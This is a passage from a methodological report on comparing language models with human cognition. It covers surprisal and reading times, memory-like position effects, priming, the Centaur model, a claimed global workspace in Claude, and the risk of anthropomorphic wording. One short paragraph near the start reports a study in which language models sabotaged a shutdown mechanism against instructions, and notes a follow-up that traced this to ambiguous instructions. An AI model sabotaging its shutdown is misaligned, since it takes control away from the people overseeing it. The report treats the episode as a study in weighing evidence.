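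To claim that a model shares a process with people, a researcher needs the equivalent of those times, along with several other things:

1. Human data on the behaviour in question, instead of an assumption about what people would do.
2. Comparable tasks, with the same materials and similar instructions. If the model can look back at the text, people should be able to as well.
3. A linking hypothesis, which states how a quantity in the model relates to a human measure. A model has no reading times, so something has to stand in for them.
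4. A signature, meaning a result that the proposed process predicts and other plausible processes don't.
5. Rival models that lack the proposed process, to see whether they fit the data equally well.

Research on AI safety shows why rival explanations matter. In one study, language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, point to a follow-up that traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. They argue that a claim about behaviour needs less evidence than a claim about the mechanism that causes it.

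### Surprisal and reading time

The comparison between word probabilities and reading times meets more of these requirements than most. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, people take longer over words they don't expect. The surprisal of a word is

S(w) = −ln p(w | the words before it)

The surprisal of a one-token word equals the model's loss on that token. For a word of several tokens, we add up the surprisals of its tokens. If a model gives "mouse" a probability of 0.5 and "moth" a probability of 0.01 after "The cat chased the", their surprisals are 0.69 and 4.61.

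The linking hypothesis is that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal. To test it, researchers fit two formulas to the times people spent on each word:

baseline: time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × position in the sentence

full: time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × position in the sentence + b₃ × surprisal

Real analyses also allow for differences between readers and often include how common each word is. If b₃ were 4 milliseconds, the full formula would predict that people spend about 16 milliseconds longer on "moth" than on "mouse", apart from any effect of length. The usual measure of fit is

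ΔLL = log-likelihood of the full formula − log-likelihood of the baseline

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted formula gives to the observed times. A higher ΔLL means that surprisal explains more of what the baseline leaves unexplained.

Surprisal does well on this test. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages, and extra reading time increased linearly with surprisal across more than 2.2 million English data points.

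### Better predictors, worse fits

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that models that were better at predicting words fit people's reading times less well, the opposite of what we might expect if readers predict words from context. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and the other came from tracking the eyes of ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, the smallest model had the best fit, measured by ΔLL, and the fit got worse with each larger model.

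Formulas based on the larger models predicted that people would read nouns, adjectives and especially names faster than they did. This may be because a large model has memorised enough text to give a politician's surname a very high probability, while an ordinary reader would be less sure of it.

The amount of training has a similar effect. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and the fit worsened with further training.

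Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch between models and human prediction to three advantages that models have over readers: far more training text, better long-term memory for it, and better short-term memory for the current text. They recommend building models with more human-like memory. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that one such change worsened the fit to reading times. Other ways of limiting a model's context have improved the fit, so the effect seems to depend on how one imitates human memory.

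Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They base this partly on how little time readers have to process each word. Readers usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning each eye movement well before it happens. Michaelov and Levy calculate that this leaves at most 450 milliseconds from the first look at one word to the decision to leave the next, which is probably too little to work out fully what the earlier text means.

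To test the idea, they followed several families of models through training. At each stage, they measured how closely a model's surprisal matched counts of word pairs, and how closely it matched reading times. The two measures rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.993 for Pythia models on one set of texts, with reading time measured as the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it.

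### Results that depend on the text

Newer evidence from Chinese shows that larger models don't always fit worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with eye-movement data from three collections of text. The table gives the average ΔLL late in training for the total time readers spent on each word.

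| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Only the comparisons within a row are meaningful, because ΔLL grows with the number of observations. The largest model fitted best for the novel, but much worse than the smallest for the encyclopaedia-style passages.

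The same models produced both patterns, so size alone can't determine the fit. The explanation based on simple statistics doesn't easily account for these results either. During training, the largest model's surprisal moved away from counts of three-word sequences by the same amount for the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell 3% from its peak for the novel and 24% for the news. Genre might explain the difference, but only one of the three texts was a story, and it differed from the others in more than genre.

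Which of two models is more "human-like" can also depend on the human measure we use. Michaelov and Levy cite evidence that better language models are better at predicting the N400, a brain response recorded from the scalp that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word. But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are worse at predicting brain activity measured by fMRI.

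### Looking inside the model for a better match

All these studies take surprisal from the model's final output. Researchers can also calculate it from an earlier layer by applying the model's last step to that layer's internal state, a technique called the logit lens. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inner layers of large models fit human data at least as well as small models do. Earlier layers matched fast responses, such as the first look at a word, and later layers matched slower ones, such as the N400.

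If this holds up, it resolves much of the puzzle about size. But *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that the analysis chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, and evaluated the fit on the same data. This gives a model with 40 layers 40 chances to fit well, the same problem as with Nguyen's 610 rules. Choosing the layer on half of the readers and testing it on the other half would be fairer.

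Untrained networks are another necessary control. Some studies predict human data from a model's whole internal state instead of from surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites work reporting that larger models do better at this mainly because their states contain more numbers, and that untrained networks of the same size achieve much of the same fit. The part of the fit that untrained networks also achieve can't come from anything the model learned about language.

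Models with similar outputs may reach them differently. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with people's guesses about how 3,085 sentences would end. Two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, gave final probabilities that correlated at 0.92. But with the logit lens, the probability of the words people guessed rose gradually through Pythia's layers, while much of the change in GPT-2 came at the very end.

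Some of this difference could come from the lens, because an early layer may hold information in a form that the model's last step can't decode. Still, if the two models compute their predictions differently, at most one of them can do it the way a reader does. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating surprisal from different models as interchangeable.

### A stricter test with misleading sentences

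A good fit on ordinary prose is weak evidence about how a model processes text, because many properties of words are correlated in such prose. Common words, for instance, tend to be short and predictable. Sentences that mislead the reader provide a stronger test. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell".

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses a method that fixes the prediction in advance:

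1. Fit the formula for reading time to ordinary sentences only.
2. Calculate the model's surprisal at the word that reveals the mistake, and use the formula to turn it into a predicted reading time.
3. Do the same for a version of the sentence that doesn't mislead.
4. Compare the predicted difference with the delay in real readers.

If surprisal fully explains difficulty, the relationship between surprisal and reading time in ordinary sentences should also hold in misleading ones. Oh and Schuler cite two studies in which the models' surprisal predicted far too small a delay there. Readers may do extra work to repair their first interpretation, or "fell" may be much less predictable for them than for the models. The size of the delay doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does rule out the simple claim that these models' surprisal accounts for human reading difficulty.

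### Position effects and memory for lists

Researchers have done much less to connect position effects in models with those in human memory, although they use the words "primacy" and "recency" for both. In the human experiments, people see or hear a list of words and then recall as many as they can. They recall the first few and last few words best, which gives a U-shaped curve like the one for many models.

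Psychologists learned about the causes of the human curve by changing the conditions. The usual explanation is that the last words are still in short-term memory when recall begins, while the first words have been rehearsed (silently repeated) more. The table compares two of these changes with changes we could make to a model.

| Change | Effect on people | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
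| People count backwards for half a minute before recalling the list | The advantage of the last words mostly disappears, but that of the first words remains | Put unrelated text between the list and the question |
| The words come more slowly | People recall early and middle words better, but the last words about as well as before | None, because a token has no duration |

Even a match on the first change would be hard to interpret. In a model, unrelated text might remove the advantage of the last items because attention often weakens with distance, while in people the counting is thought to displace words from short-term memory.

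The tasks also differ in that people can no longer see the list when they recall it, while a model can still access its prompt when it answers. A fairer comparison with the 20-passage test would ask people to answer questions with all the passages in front of them. They might just look up the answers, and then there would be no human U-shaped curve to compare with the model's.

Chowdhury found a U-shaped pattern of influence even in an untrained transformer, so the network's architecture could also explain the pattern without any memory process. To argue for something like human rehearsal, we would need a result that we'd expect from rehearsal but not from the architecture alone.

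### Entrainment and priming

Contextual entrainment resembles priming because in both cases a recent word affects what comes later. Niu and colleagues avoid the comparison and write that their term doesn't suggest that language models "in any way replicate human brains or cognition".

To make the comparison, a researcher would first have to connect two different measures. In a classic priming experiment, people see strings of letters and decide whether each one is a word. They recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after an unrelated word. This priming effect is a difference in response time, measured in milliseconds, while entrainment is a change in a logit or probability.

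Surprisal could link a model's probabilities to human reading times. In Llama-3.1-8B, repetition raises a random word's average probability from 0.0003 to 0.0035, which corresponds to a drop in surprisal of roughly 2.5 nats. At an invented rate of 4 milliseconds per nat, people should read the repeated word about 10 milliseconds faster.

If people did, the result would support a shared effect of repetition but not a shared process. A simple program that stores recent words and raises their probability could make the same prediction. Two further experiments would be more informative:

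- Measure related words as well as repeated ones. Entrainment concerns the same token, while "bread" primes "butter", a different word. We could test whether "bread" raises the probability of "butter" in contexts where neither word fits particularly well.
- Vary the distance. In people, the effect of a related word usually fades within seconds or after a few other words, but the effect of an exact repetition can last much longer. We could insert between 1 and 1,000 tokens and see whether the model's two effects fade at similarly different rates.

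The second experiment still requires a way to convert tokens into time. It would also need people to read the same material, because typical priming experiments use single words while the entrainment experiments use sentences.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one such model, Centaur. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B to predict each participant's next choice in text versions of 160 psychology experiments. The data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

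Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, even though psychologists had designed many of those models for specific tasks. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

Critics, including Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, object that accurate predictions don't show that Centaur works like a mind. They point out, for example, that it can repeat lists of digits far longer than any person could remember. It therefore fails to reproduce a well-known limit of human short-term memory, which is unsurprising because its design keeps the whole list in context.

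Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on altered experiments, and the results make it less likely that the model merely memorised the answers. They also report that fine-tuning made its internal states better at predicting people's brain activity. The fine-tuned model and the original have the same number of units, so larger internal states can't explain the improvement. But two systems can contain some of the same information about a task and still process it differently.

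Much of the dispute is about what "capture" means. There is strong evidence that Centaur predicts choices in a wide range of experiments. The model could help psychologists find regularities that their theories miss, however it works internally. The digit test is evidence against the stronger claim that Centaur has the same memory limits as people and reaches its answers the same way.

### A "global workspace" in Claude

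In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a claim about a process inside one of the company's own models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the term "global workspace" from neuroscience. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a theory that many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and that we become conscious of information when it is broadcast widely enough for many of them to use.

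Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the study by Gurnee and colleagues, calls the study's method the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one list changes when we slightly change each number in another. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found with this lens form what they call the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache locate it in a band of the model's middle layers in their commentary.

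According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a post summarising the findings, these patterns are smaller than the model's other representations but still causally affect its performance on some tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using them, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". That phrase is an interpretation of what an experiment can measure, which is a fall in scores on particular tasks.

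The table separates the results from the theory.

| Reported result | Description without the theory | What the theory says about people |
|---|---|---|
| Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can give the country's capital, currency or continent | Several later computations depend on the same internal state | Many brain processes receive information once it is conscious |
| The model can put the content of these patterns into words | The patterns affect which words the model produces about them | People can report what they are conscious of |
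| Blocking the patterns harms some tasks but not fluent conversation | Some tasks depend on these patterns more than others do | Deliberate reasoning needs conscious access, and much routine processing doesn't |

The finding in the middle column would be interesting by itself, because it describes a part of the model that several abilities share and has support from an intervention. As with attention heads, we would also want to know what happens after blocking random patterns of the same size.

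The results are consistent with the right-hand column but don't require it. In a spreadsheet, one cell might contain the name of a country, which formulas elsewhere use to look up the capital, the currency and the continent. The cell's content is available to many processes, can be displayed, and is necessary for all three answers, but clearing it wouldn't affect the rest of the spreadsheet. Nobody would call the cell a workspace in Dehaene's sense, so these features can't be enough to make something a workspace.

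Studies of perception suggest a more specific signature. When people see a faint image, their brain activity often dies away if they don't notice it, but suddenly spreads and continues for a while if they do. Neuroscientists call this sudden spread ignition. We could gradually strengthen the evidence for "France" in a prompt and see whether the pattern jumps in strength at some point, and whether all the abilities that depend on it appear at that point too. A gradual increase would weaken the comparison with the human theory, though it wouldn't affect the finding that the abilities share an internal state.

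Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to those questions. Their involvement probably improved the comparison with the brain, but it also means that their commentary isn't a fully separate check on a finished study.

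None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the topic with brain activity that neuroscientists and philosophers sometimes call "consciously accessible", meaning that people can describe it, control it and reason with it. Philosophers dispute whether these abilities are enough for experience, even in people. Hugging Face's account also concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

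### When a failed test means less than it seems

Researchers can see a human process in a model where there isn't one, but they can also miss an ability because the model expresses it differently or makes unfamiliar mistakes. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows up on a particular occasion.

In a false-belief test, a child might see that a sweet box contains a pencil, then be asked what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect. To answer "sweets", the child has to set aside what it knows. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions might respond with more questions and so fail the test as written. But if we compare the probabilities it assigns to the two possible endings, "sweets" might get 0.6 and "pencil" 0.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on false beliefs in which probabilities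 can reveal an ability that the required format hides.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call such obstacles auxiliary factors and argue that neither a success nor a failure is conclusive. They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", dismissing an ability because the mechanism behind it isn't human. Their warning is sound for claims about abilities, because a model that reliably works out what the friend expects has that ability whatever its mechanism. But a cognitive-process claim is about the mechanism, so a difference from the human mechanism counts directly against it.

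Inspecting the model can help identify auxiliary factors. But Millière and Rathkopf note that researchers can sometimes decode information that the model doesn't rely on, and then mistake it for a human-like step in its reasoning.

Tests can also set the human standard too high. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", a bias in which people judge other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. If a model gets 90% of difficult grammar questions right, it may seem to lack a rule, but we attribute the same score in a person to tiredness or inattention. Researchers can correct for this by giving people the same questions under the same conditions.

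Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models: The Need for Nuance in Current Debates*, suggest several ways to make tests more comparable. Researchers could ask a model the same question many times with some randomness, much as psychologists ask many people, and they could reword each question. They could also record how confident the model was, because a wrong answer with a probability of 51% means something different from one with 99%. However, the repeated answers all come from one model rather than from different people, so they mainly measure how stable that model is.

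Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, distinguishes a model from the characters it simulates. The same model can write as a professor or as a six-year-old, and the six-year-old should fail some tests that the professor passes. On this view, saying that language models cannot do a task only means that nobody has yet found a simulated character that can.

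A researcher should therefore report which character a prompt sets up, and vary it before drawing conclusions about the model. But if researchers had to try every possible character first, no failure could count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. It seems better to report what was tried, for example that the model failed with all 50 prompts and all 10 characters it was tested with. Some limits also apply to every character. Milička's example is counting letters, which is difficult for models that receive pieces of words as single tokens.

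### Whether to use mental words at all

A researcher can report all these results accurately and still have to choose between writing that a model "forgot" an instruction and that the instruction no longer affected its output. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often scientists choose human-like wording. They used a score based on another language model:

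A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

We hide the word for the system in a sentence and compare how likely pronouns for people and pronouns for things are in its place. A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Among computer science papers that mention language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

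The score detects wording, which needn't affect the research. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with five assumptions that can come with it:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models.
- Models need to reason about human values to be safe.
- Tests for people are the right tests for models.
- Human-like behaviour deserves human-like judgements about intentions.
- Talking to a model is like talking to a person.

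The third assumption matters most for the comparisons in this section. A test designed for people can miss a model's characteristic weaknesses. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work in which language models' accuracy depended on how probable the task and its wording were in the training text. Someone designing a test for people would have no reason to vary these probabilities.

Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with useful ideas, such as asking a model to work step by step. They recommend developing other approaches alongside these comparisons.

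Van Dijk and colleagues defend mental words such as "want" and "think" on practical grounds. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume that they want to catch the bus and can predict that they will wave at the driver, without knowing anything about their brain. Similarly, assuming that "the chatbot thinks I mean the city, not the state" may be the quickest way to predict its next answer and decide what to type.

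They also accept that scientists may need an explanation that fits with other theories and covers many cases, and "the chatbot thinks" may do neither. So a user and a researcher could reasonably describe the same answer in different words. But the user's description is a poor experimental hypothesis unless someone works out what it predicts. Here, for example, adding "the city" to the prompt should change the answer, but adding a phrase of the same length that doesn't resolve the ambiguity should not.

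Milička instead argues that we may cautiously describe a simulated character in human terms, but should never describe the model itself that way except as a metaphor. This distinction works well for "the character is angry", which we could also write about a character in a novel. It helps less with context use, because entrainment and position effects belong to the model and may appear regardless of which character is speaking.

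### "Attention" and "use"

Someone could object that this report's language isn't neutral either. "Attention" is a psychological term, and "use" suggests a user with a purpose. If "the model was distracted" assumes too much, it isn't obvious why "the head attends to the first token" is acceptable.

These words do have human associations, and replacing them all would be impractical. But we can check whether a particular claim depends on those associations by replacing the word with its definition and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

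"The head attends mostly to the first token" can be restated as "the first token has the largest weight in the head's average", which is still true and testable. The formula doesn't imply that the model considers the first token most important. That conclusion comes from the everyday meaning of "attention", and it can be false, as attention sinks show.

"Use" passes the same test if we define it by an intervention. "The model uses the second paragraph" then means that changing the paragraph changes the output, compared with a suitable control. A thermostat uses the room's temperature in this sense. The definition doesn't refer to purpose, and an experiment can show that such a claim is wrong.

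"Forgot" is harder to replace because it could mean that an instruction no longer affects the output or that the model's internal states no longer contain it. Liu and Liu's smaller model could still retrieve a disclosure that no longer affected its advice, so it "forgot" the disclosure in the first sense but not the second.
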